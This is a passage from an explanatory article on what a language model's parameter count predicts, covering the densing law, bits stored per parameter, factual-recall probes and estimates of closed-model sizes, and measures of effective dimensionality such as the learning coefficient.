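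3. To rate another model, they ran both steps backwards. Its score gave a loss, and the loss gave the size a reference model would need if it trained on 1 trillion tokens.
4. They divided this size by the model's real parameter count.

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 base models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density so far:

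ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

Here ρ_max is the highest density, *t* is the number of days since Llama 1 came out, and *A* and *B* are fitted constants. *A* was about 0.0073, so the highest density doubled about every 95 days (ln 2 / 0.0073). Xiao and colleagues call this the densing law.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in November 2025 that covers 51 models released up to April 2025. Its estimate of the doubling time is about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's news item *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls to about one-eleventh in a year. Xiao and colleagues note that the price of a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 also fell, from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, though cheaper hardware and better software for running models contributed to the drop.

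### Objections to the densing law

Capability density doesn't account for how much compute went into training. In the post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence ask whether the law could simply result from developers spending ever more compute on small models. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula suggests that this could explain much of the trend. It predicts the same loss for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens as for a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model's density would be 2.9, close to the best in the preprint, without any improvement in data quality or training methods. This may be one reason density has grown so much faster than the efficiency of algorithms, which Epoch AI found to triple each year.

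Benjamin and Lawrence also object, without going into detail, that the reference models are tiny and that the analysis leaves out obvious confounding factors. They agree that scores on standard tests have risen for models of a fixed size, often dramatically.

Density also depends on the choice of tests. Qwen3-4B scores about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which has 168 times as many parameters, on the programming test EvalPlus, but 14 points lower on MMLU, a broad exam. Its density would therefore be much higher if measured on programming alone than on a broad exam. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found no densing trend for factual recall.

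Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, could produce a trend of its own. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that it inflates both scores and the apparent rate of progress. Newer models are more exposed because the questions have been online for longer. Small errors in measured performance also become large errors in density, because performance changes so slowly with size. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens needs 12.6 billion parameters for a loss of 2.05 and 19.2 billion for 2.03. Underestimating the loss by 1% would therefore raise the density by about 50%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers have tuned their models to the tests, and they plan to use new tests.

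This problem is worse because the law describes only the best model at each date. The model with the highest density is more likely than others to have an inflated score, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to rise as developers release more models, even if the typical model does not improve. Most developers may also progress more slowly than the record. The Qwen team reports that its Qwen3 base models roughly match Qwen2.5 models about twice their size. The two generations came out about seven months apart, and the published law implies a fourfold gain over that time.

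Shrinking a model does not automatically make it denser. Xiao and colleagues looked at several models made from larger ones by distillation or by cutting out parts of the network. Only one, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than its parent. They suspect the others had too little training after they were shrunk.

### Where size still predicts performance

Scaling laws describe how performance changes when only a model's size and the amount of training data change. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers studying them usually hold everything else constant, including the design of the network and the source of the data. Under those conditions larger models usually do better, even outside ordinary language. *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* tested models that learn from DNA sequences and found that larger ones tended to do better when the design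 and training data stayed the same. One family did not follow this pattern, possibly because of flaws in its development. Each family also started from a different level of performance, like the invented families A and B.

The Qwen3 base models are a good example because they share a design and a training programme. The six that are not mixtures of experts have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Across the 15 tests, the larger model scores higher in 72 of the 75 comparisons between one size and the next. On MMLU-Pro, the scores rise with size from 24.7 to 36.8, 50.6, 56.7, 61.0 and 65.5. Doubling the number of parameters adds about 8 points between the two smallest models, but only about 4 between the two largest.

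## What does a parameter count predict well?

A parameter count is a much better predictor of how many facts a model can store than of what the model can do. A skill can take up little space. For example, one short rule for long addition works for every pair of numbers. But a model can't work out the year a particular museum opened from anything else it has learned, so it has to store that year separately.

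### How many bits a parameter stores

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, used above to convert synapses into parameters, come from experiments that filled small models with data of known size.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented many people and wrote a short biography of each. They drew the birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, so they could calculate exactly how much information a biography held. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits, one of 300 universities takes 8.2 bits, and all the details together take 47.6 bits. In a set of a million people, each name adds about 7 bits, for a total of about 55 million bits.

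They trained models from scratch on these biographies, showing each fact 1,000 times in varying sentences. They used how well a model predicted the facts to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored. This came to about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes. At that rate, a model with about 27 million parameters could store the facts about all million people.

When each fact came up only 100 times in training, the models stored only 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li also added seven times as much junk text, storage of the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two. A parameter can therefore store two bits after thorough training on clean data, but a model trained on ordinary web text probably stores less per parameter.

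In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured how many bits a trained model saved in describing its training data. This saving rose as they added sequences, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter across models. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision added no storage.

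The lowest figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from research on grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how much their own models could memorise by training them to match random inputs to random labels.

Several features of Song and Ye's training setup probably lowered the result. They used strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off a random fifth of some of the network's signals during training. Both make memorising harder. The models also had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and each example gave them just one label to learn, whereas Morris and colleagues scored every token in a sequence. Song and Ye weren't trying to explain the gap, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

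Another recent experiment appears to contradict the link between a model's size and how much it can store. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could learn a given set of random facts perfectly. They tuned the training far more thoroughly than earlier researchers had and showed each model every fact up to 40,000 times. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They suggest that language models may hold much more knowledge than earlier estimates imply.

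But that result doesn't count the parameters in the table that turns tokens into numbers, which gained a row for every new person or thing in the data. For the largest set, which had 49,920 facts, the rest of the network had only 4,617 parameters. The facts amount to about 700,000 bits, or 152 bits for each of those parameters. That is several times what a 32-bit number can hold, so the table must have stored most of the information. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger sets, close to the result from the invented biographies.

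| Experiment | What the model memorised | Conditions | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, every token scored | A million training steps | 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, one token per name | Up to 40,000 exposures, thorough tuning | 2.0–2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies in English | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per example | Strong weight decay, dropout, tiny models | 0.8 |

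The gap between 2 and 3.6 probably arises because the biographies were written in ordinary sentences. A model had to learn how those sentences work as well as the facts in them, and Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts. The highest figure in the table is more than four times the lowest, so converting parameters into bits requires specifying the kind of material and training. With those fixed, twice as many parameters store roughly twice as much.

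### Recall in real models

Nobody knows how many bits of fact the training text of commercial models contains, so Bojie Li (not the Li of the biography experiments) gave such models a quiz. His Incompressible Knowledge Probes are 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of a little-known journal or the specialty of an obscure computer scientist. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits to specify.

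The questions form seven tiers of 200, from famous facts to very obscure ones. A question's tier depends on which of six reference models of increasing size could answer it. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answered it and one with 7 billion did not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer.

The first version of the paper appeared in April 2026 and covered 89 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and the fitted line accounted for 92% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.92). Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better (R² = 0.79) than active parameters did (0.51). A later revision with 93 models gives an R² of 0.91 for the whole set. For mixture-of-experts models, it gives 0.67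 for total parameters and 0.41 for active parameters. In the revision, accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size.

The choice of questions favours this result to some extent. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. This removes badly worded questions, but also cases where the smaller model really did know more. Filtering based on six models can't by itself create a trend across 93, though it may make the trend look tidier.

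The advantage of total over active parameters is also smaller than it looks from the R² values. Most of the mixture-of-experts models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a quantity that varies so little can't explain much. In the first version, estimates of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.69 when based on active parameters and 1.49 when based on total parameters.

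A controlled experiment provides better evidence that inactive parameters store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. Their storage was lower than an ordinary model's by a factor of 1.3, but it would have been lower by a factor of about 11 if only the parameters in use had stored facts.

### Facts and skills over time

Newer models don't score higher on the quiz than older ones of the same size, which suggests that developers aren't learning to pack more facts into each parameter. In the revised paper, accuracy at a fixed size rises by about 0.1 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would predict 1.3 points a month.

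Li compared this with developers' published scores on standard tests, including GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA, which has short factual ones.

| Test | Open models | R² with the logarithm of size | R² of Li's quiz for the same models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
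| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Li's quiz | 93 | 0.91 | – | 0.09 |

On GPQA Diamond, a model scores about 24 points higher than a model of the same size released a year earlier. Contamination and tuning to the tests may explain some of that gain, but better training also improves reasoning, which GPQA Diamond requires a lot of. SimpleQA is a useful check on Li's quiz because someone other than Li wrote the questions. The result is the same, though for only ten models.

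Longer reasoning helps recall less reliably than it helps mathematics. Across 30 models that can run with or without reasoning, using it raised the quiz score by 2.3 points on average, and 12 models did not improve. But DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points with the same weights, more than a typical model gains from being ten times larger.

### Guessing the size of closed models

Li also ran the calculation backwards to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a number that spread quickly on social media. Two outside researchers then reran the code and found two serious problems.

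One was in the scoring. A correct answer earned a point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point, so a small model that guesses at hard questions can get a negative score for a tier. The code replaced every negative tier score with zero, contrary to the paper's description. This floor raised the scores of small models, which flattened the line. A tenfold increase in size added about 15 points with the floor and about 28 without it. A model that scores 10 points higher than another is therefore estimated to be 4.8 times as large with the floor, but only 2.3 times as large without it.

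The other problem was that 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For instance, several researchers might share the name in a question. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Most of the drop came from removing the floor, which alone took one estimate from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion.

| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Parameters | 90% interval |
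| --- | --- | --- |
| First version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29 trillion |
| Outside re-analysis | 1.5 trillion | 0.3–8.3 trillion |
| Revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

The two researchers took the drop as a sign that the method depends too much on scoring choices. They did not offer 1.5 trillion as the true size. The paper's author accepted the criticism, reported that other combinations of choices gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and agreed that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant.

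The re-analysis found no improvement over time in any of its checks, with or without the floor. Size still predicted recall, though R² fell to about 0.8 without the floor. In the revision, which uses the new scoring, total parameters still predict recall better than active parameters do.

Refusals remain a problem for the estimates. The revised paper puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 892 billion parameters and the newer Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the lower figure to the later Opus models refusing to answer far more often, and treats such estimates as lower limits.

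Where the revised estimates can be checked against outside information, they are about as accurate as their wide intervals suggest. They put Grok 3 and Grok 4 at about 2 trillion parameters each, while Elon Musk's statement about Grok 5 implies that each has about 3 trillion. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, which is too wide to show whether it is larger or smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

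Other methods from 2026 are no more precise. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) sets lower limits on model size based on how well models recall famous texts. For 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, the limits were all correct but ranged from 11 to 86% of the true size. Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro both have about a trillion parameters, yet the formula gave 667 billion for the first and 198 billion for the second. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the limited information that commercial services return. Its estimates for open models above 3 billion parameters were off by about 53% on average.

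### Memory, running costs and a ceiling on facts

A parameter count is most reliable for practical questions about running a model, such as how much memory it needs. At 8 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes for its weights alone. At 4 bits it needs half of that, but the model may lose some knowledge. In the biography experiments, reducing the weights to 8 bits did not reduce the knowledge the models stored, while reducing them to 4 bits lowered it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

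Nikolić notes that size also largely determines how much computation is needed to serve a model, and through that its price and speed. For a mixture-of-experts model, this computation depends on the number of active parameters. At two operations per active parameter, Kimi K3 does about 208 billion operations per token and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 98 billion. The computation for a whole answer also depends on its length, so DeepSeek V4-Pro would need more than Kimi K3 if it wrote more than about twice as many tokens.

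A model's parameter count also limits how many facts it can store in its weights, though not how many it can look up with a search tool. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters can store at most 8 billion bits of factual knowledge, however well it is trained.

Large models are probably far below this ceiling for the kind of facts people ask about. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than 200 times as many parameters, yet without reasoning it answered only 16.5% of the questions in the sixth tier of Li's quiz. A lack of space is unlikely to explain this score. Obscure facts may appear too rarely in the training text, among too much other material, for the model to retain them.

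If so, the close link between size and recall depends on developers training their models in broadly similar ways. A developer could train a small model heavily on obscure facts so that it outscored a much larger one on the quiz. An estimate of the small model's size based on its score would then be far too high.

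## How many of a network's parameters does its solution depend on?

Two networks with the same number of parameters can store about the same amount of information, but one may have learned a simple rule and the other a long list of exceptions. The parameter count doesn't distinguish them, because many changes to a network's weights leave its behaviour the same. Researchers have developed several estimates of how many parameters a solution depends on. These estimates explain some results that a parameter count can't, but two of them can differ by a factor of more than ten thousand for the same language model, and a network with a higher estimate isn't necessarily more capable.

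Some of the redundancy is easy to see. If a unit passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, you can double its bias and incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights without changing what the network computes. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, also makes no difference. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, give a more extreme example, a model whose prediction is the sum of its parameters. Such a model can make the same predictions with one parameter as with a million.

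The amount of data also limits how many parameters training can determine. In a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by one parameter and adds the results, 100 training examples can determine at most 100 independent combinations of parameters. If the model has 1,000 parameters, they can change in at least 900 independent ways without altering its predictions on those examples.

### Double descent

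Statisticians traditionally expected a model's error on new data to fall and then rise as they added parameters. A model with too few can't capture the pattern in its training data, while one with too many also fits the noise, which is called overfitting. In many networks, however, the error falls again as the model keeps growing, a pattern called double descent. Maddox and colleagues trace the observation to work from 1989, but it became widely known only in 2019, when Belkin and colleagues described it again and Nakkiran and colleagues showed it in modern deep networks.

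The error peaks roughly where a model has just enough parameters to fit all its training examples. Such a model has hardly any choice of solution, and may need extreme parameter values to fit the noise. A much larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and Maddox and colleagues argue that training then tends to find a solution in a large, flat region, where the exact parameter values matter less.

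Double descent doesn't require a neural network or useful extra parameters. Maddox and colleagues gave a linear model 200 data points and a growing number of features. The first 20 features carried information about the answer, and the rest were pure noise. As features were added, the error on new data still followed the double-descent curve, going down, up and down again. A parameter count can't explain such a curve, because the count only goes up.

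Language models are usually trained on many more tokens than they have parameters, so double descent of this kind matters mainly for networks trained many times over on a limited dataset.

### Directions that the data pin down

One can picture the loss as a landscape in which each point is a setting of the parameters and its height is the loss. A trained network sits near the bottom of a valley. The ground rises steeply in some directions, where a small change to the parameters raises the loss a lot, and is almost flat in others.

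The Hessian describes this shape. It is a table of the second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each parameter. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along a set of perpendicular directions, so a large eigenvalue means a steep valley wall and an eigenvalue near zero means flat ground. The *effective dimensionality of the weights* adds up these directions, giving each a value between 0 and 1:

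effective dimensionality = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

Here λᵢ is the eigenvalue for direction *i*, and α is a positive constant that the researcher chooses. A direction counts as almost 1 if its eigenvalue is far above α and almost 0 if it is far below. The total is a count of directions in which the weights could change, not directions in which the units' activity varies.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. α expresses how certain one was about each parameter before seeing any data, and each term in the sum is the fraction by which the data reduced the initial uncertainty.

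The table works through a model with four parameters.

| Eigenvalue | Contribution if α = 1 | Contribution if α = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Total | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The same model therefore uses 2.4 or 3.5 of its four parameters, depending on α. Summing the loss over 100 training examples instead of averaging it also changes the count, because it multiplies every eigenvalue by 100, which has the same effect as lowering α from 1 to 0.01. The measure is more useful for comparing networks under identical settings than for counting the parameters that any one of them uses.

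Large networks have too many eigenvalues to calculate them all. For their image classifiers, Maddox and colleagues used only the 100 largest, reasoning that most of the others are close to zero. This limits the total to 100, however large the network. But very small eigenvalues could still matter if there are enough of them. If α is 1, a million eigenvalues of 0.001 would add about 1,000 to the total.

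### The experiments of 2020

To test whether the flat directions matter, Maddox and colleagues trained a network with 2,181 parameters to classify 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. They then moved its parameters by about half the length of the whole parameter vector within the 500 flattest directions. This did not change the label the network gave to any point. Moving the parameters a hundredth as far within the three steepest directions changed its classifications substantially.

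Maddox and colleagues then trained ResNet18 networks, a standard design for recognising images, on photographs in 100 categories, varying the networks' width. The loss on new images showed double descent. Among the networks wide enough to fit their training data, effective dimensionality followed this loss closely. The wider of these networks had more parameters but lower effective dimensionality, and they predicted better. The researchers calculated effective dimensionality from the training images alone.

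They also varied the width and depth of a convolutional network. Wide, shallow networks fitted the training images but did badly on new ones, and had a high effective dimensionality. Deeper networks did better on new images and had a lower effective dimensionality, even when the number of parameters was the same.

These are good reasons to think that adding parameters can make a network's solution simpler. But the comparison works only between networks that fit their training data about equally well, because the loss can also be flat around a network that has learned very little. Maddox and colleagues included only networks with a training loss below 0.1 in their correlations.

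Their results also don't show that counting directions is the best way to predict performance. They compared effective dimensionality with several other measures, including the logarithm of the path-norm, which depends only on the sizes of the weights. Effective dimensionality correlated more strongly with performance than this measure in three of six comparisons, and less strongly in the other three. Maddox and colleagues prefer effective dimensionality because it offers an explanation, and because the path-norm is sensitive to details such as the sizes of the networks.

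Instead of the Hessian, Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, used the Fisher information, which measures how much a network's predicted probabilities change when its parameters do. In their image classifiers, the share of parameters that counted as active and the error on new data both fell as the networks grew. The number of active parameters may still have risen, because the larger networks had more parameters in total. The count also depends on the assumed number of training examples. For one network with about 100,000 parameters, the count was about 23,500 assuming 500,000 examples and 33,900 assuming 10 million.

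### The learning coefficient

A network with just two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows what can go wrong with the Hessian. It multiplies its input *x* by *b* and then by *a*, so its output is *y* = *abx*. Suppose the right output is always zero. The network is then perfect whenever *a* or *b* is zero, and its loss is *a*²*b*² if the inputs have an average square of 1.

Three of its perfect settings get very different values for effective dimensionality when α is 1:

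- With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0, the eigenvalues are 200 and 0, so the effective dimensionality is 0.995.
- With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, they are 0.02 and 0, which gives 0.02.
- With both parameters at zero, the Hessian is zero everywhere and so is the effective dimensionality.

All three settings compute the same function, so a good measure of the solution's complexity should give them the same value. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on how a model is parametrised, and they compare only models with the same parametrisation. This restriction doesn't solve the problem here, because the three settings belong to the same model.

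The *learning coefficient* avoids this by asking how much room there is around a solution. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameter settings can produce the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to individual trained networks. They consider all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum, and ask how quickly the volume *V* of this region shrinks as ε approaches zero:

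V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−ln ε)^(m−1)

- λ is the learning coefficient. By convention it has the same letter as the eigenvalues, but it is a different quantity.
- *c* is a constant.
- *m* is a whole number, usually of less interest. If it is 1, the last factor disappears.

In a regular model, every parameter setting gives a different function, and the loss curves upwards from its minimum in every direction. The learning coefficient, λ, of such a model is *d*/2, where *d* is the number of parameters. Other models can have a smaller λ, and 2λ then serves as an effective number of parameters. λ is also about the number of extra bits needed to specify a good enough setting when an already small tolerance on the loss is halved.

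For *y* = *abx*, the volume has an exact formula. Within the square where *a* and *b* both lie between −1 and 1, the area with *a*²*b*² below ε is 4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The power of ε is 1/2, so the learning coefficient is 1/2. A regular model with two parameters, such as one with loss *a*² + *b*², has a coefficient of 1. The table shows how much of the square has a loss below ε for each model.

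| Tolerance ε | Regular model, loss a² + b² | y = abx, loss a²b² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

The formula in Kurumadani (2026), *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, also gives 1/2. The coefficient is the same at the settings with *a* = 10 and *a* = 0.1, even though the Hessian differs greatly between them. Doubling the coefficient gives one effective parameter, as expected, because only the product of *a* and *b* affects the output. More generally, Lau and colleagues proved that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameters.

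Watanabe also showed that a model trained on *n* examples has an expected excess error on new data of about λ/*n*, compared with *d*/(2*n*) for a regular model with *d* parameters. A model with a million parameters and a coefficient λ of 1,000 would therefore predict about as well as a regular model with 2,000 parameters that could fit the data equally well. This result holds for Bayesian learning, which averages over many parameter settings, but need not hold for ordinary training, which produces a single setting.

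### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians have worked out exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of network, so for most networks researchers have to estimate them. The method of Lau and colleagues starts from the trained weights and moves them in many small, partly random steps, with one force pulling them towards low loss and another pulling them back to the start. It then compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

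estimated λ = nβ × (average loss after moving − loss before moving)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and β sets how strongly the loss guides the steps. If the loss hardly rises, many nearby settings are almost as good and the estimate is low.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have many layers but leave out the simple function that each unit normally applies to its total. The estimates matched the exact coefficients that Miki Aoyagi had derived for these networks, in models with up to 100 million parameters. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) also found that the estimate stays the same under the rescaling described above, where the weights into a unit grow and those out of it shrink. This required suitably adjusting the random steps, so the invariance that Lau and colleagues proved doesn't automatically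 carry over to estimates.

Deep linear networks are a limited test, because all their layers together do no more than a single layer could. For an ordinary image classifier, Lau and colleagues had no exact value to check their estimates against, so they could look only at relative changes. Larger training steps, smaller batches of images and more momentum each lowered the coefficient and raised accuracy on new images, even though most of the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly.

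### Does the coefficient predict how far a model can shrink?

If many nearby settings of a network's weights work about as well, rounding the weights should do little harm. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. Copies of the models saved at many points in training are publicly available.

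Anyone sending *n* data points can shorten the message by describing a model and then using it to encode the data. Urdshals and colleagues began by proving that the message can be as little as about λ × log *n* longer than if the sender already knew the true source of the data. With a million data points, that is about 20 bits for each unit of λ. For a regular model, the extra length would be (*d*/2) × log *n*.

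They then quantized each model by rounding every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values, and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. An increase of 0.5 is fairly large, since it cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by about 39%, but other limits gave similar results. Across much of training, the number of values a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated coefficient (R² of at least 0.98), in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

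The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lines connect copies of the same model from different points in training, and both quantities tend to rise as training goes on. Urdshals and colleagues report that plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves, so any other quantity that grew steadily during training might fit about as well. They also left some points out of the fits and have no result for the last copies of two small models, because their rounding method failed on those copies.

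Other ways of shrinking or disturbing the models gave less tidy results. Replacing large tables of weights with products of smaller ones mostly showed the expected link with the coefficient, but in the largest model the link disappeared late in training. Adding random noise to the weights showed a clear link only when the noise was proportional to each weight. Removing randomly chosen attention heads (parts of the attention layers) gave curves too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

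The size of the estimates is harder to believe, because they are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. Taken literally, the theory implies that a model with 6.9 billion parameters and a coefficient of 500 would need less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight at the chosen limit. No method that rounds each weight separately can get close to that. Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic and warn that the estimates depend on β. They could not use the value of β that the theory recommends because it made the calculation unstable. They therefore compare estimates only within the same model. Each estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on one high-end chip.

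By a rival measure, a network's solution depends on far more of its parameters. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that randomly drawn weights would produce a network that behaves almost exactly like a trained one. For the Pythia model with 31 million parameters, their estimate was one in a number with 360 million zeros. They then varied how much the behaviour could differ, and found that the volume of suitable settings shrank as if every parameter counted. The volume scaled as the allowed difference raised to the power of half the parameter count, or about 15 million. The learning coefficients that Urdshals and colleagues estimated for Pythia models, by contrast, are in the hundreds.

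Scherlis and Belrose suggest two possible explanations for the gap. Their method requires the network to keep behaving the same way, whereas the learning coefficient requires only that its loss stay low. They also used the random starting weights as a reference. Their method may also miss flat directions, because it measures how far the weights can move in random directions, and a random direction almost always includes a little of a steep one.

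According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), earlier researchers had applied the coefficient to Pythia and to a 9-billion-parameter model that scores other models' answers, but had not tested it on these large models against any independently identified mechanism. They also had no standard for how far the random steps should move the weights, and had not shown that the estimate adds anything to the simpler Fisher information.

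### Fine-tuning with 200 numbers

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) measures how few numbers it takes to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. The researchers let the whole set of parameters move only along a limited number of random directions. Training then chose one number for each direction, the distance to move along it. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of directions that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

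Adjusting 207 numbers was enough to teach RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 335 million parameters, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. That is one number for every 1.6 million parameters. Recognising duplicate questions took 774. Because the directions were random, the researchers consider their estimate crude and think the true dimension is probably much lower. According to Urdshals and colleagues, the finding led to low-rank adaptation, now a common way to fine-tune large models with fewer computing resources.

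The model needs more than 207 parameters for this task. The other 335 million hold everything it learned about language before fine-tuning, and the 207 only adapt that knowledge to a yes-or-no question. Reaching 90% of full performance is also easier than it sounds, because guessing gets about half the answers right on such a question if both answers are equally common.

A smaller intrinsic dimension may be a sign of a better model, because a model that already represents the meaning of sentences well needs less adjustment to compare them. RoBERTa-Base, the smaller version, needed 896 numbers for each of the two tasks. Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning relates to the effective dimension of the whole model.

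### Complex without being capable

A network can have a very complex solution and no useful ability. Abbas and colleagues showed this by replacing labels on their training images with random ones. As they raised the share of random labels from 20% to 100%, the networks needed more active parameters to fit the training labels and did worse on new images. When every label was random, the networks could only memorise which label went with which image. The models in the storage experiments likewise filled their capacity by memorising random sequences, without learning any skill.

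Scherlis and Belrose found something similar when they trained an image classifier to do badly on a hidden set of images but well on its normal training images. By their measure, this network was more complex than an ordinary one, and it did worse on new images.

Yet complexity also rises when a network learns something useful. In the Pythia models, the estimated learning coefficient mostly grew during training, as the models became better at predicting text. But among image classifiers that all fitted their training data, the better ones had lower coefficients. So we can't tell from a higher coefficient alone whether one network has learned more about the world than another or memorised more noise. We would also need to know how well each network performs, which is what the proxy was supposed to reveal.

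The learning coefficient may be more useful for following a single network over time. Hoogland and colleagues found that, in small language models, it changes at points in training when new internal structures form. If the coefficient shifts before a new ability becomes visible in tests, it could serve as a warning. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, notes that researchers have so far matched these shifts to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict one.

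## How many dimensions does the activity of a brain or network occupy?

The activity of a brain or artificial network usually varies in far fewer independent ways, or dimensions, than there are neurons or units. The number depends on the task, how much of the system researchers record and how they count dimensions. Pure noise has the most dimensions, and networks whose activity has more dimensions perform better in some groups but not in others.

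### Counting dimensions

The dimensionality of activity, unlike the effective dimensionality of the weights, describes what the neurons or units do as the input changes. If each neuron has its own axis showing how active it is, the activity of three neurons at one moment, or in response to one image, is a point in three-dimensional space, and the activity of 10,000 neurons is a point in a space with 10,000 axes. Many moments or images make a cloud of points. The cloud is a straight line if the activity of all the neurons rises and falls together, however many neurons there are, but it spreads out in every direction if they all vary independently.

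Researchers describe the shape of the cloud with a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. Its eigenvalues λ are the variances of the cloud along a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components. The *participation ratio* turns them into a graded count of dimensions:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

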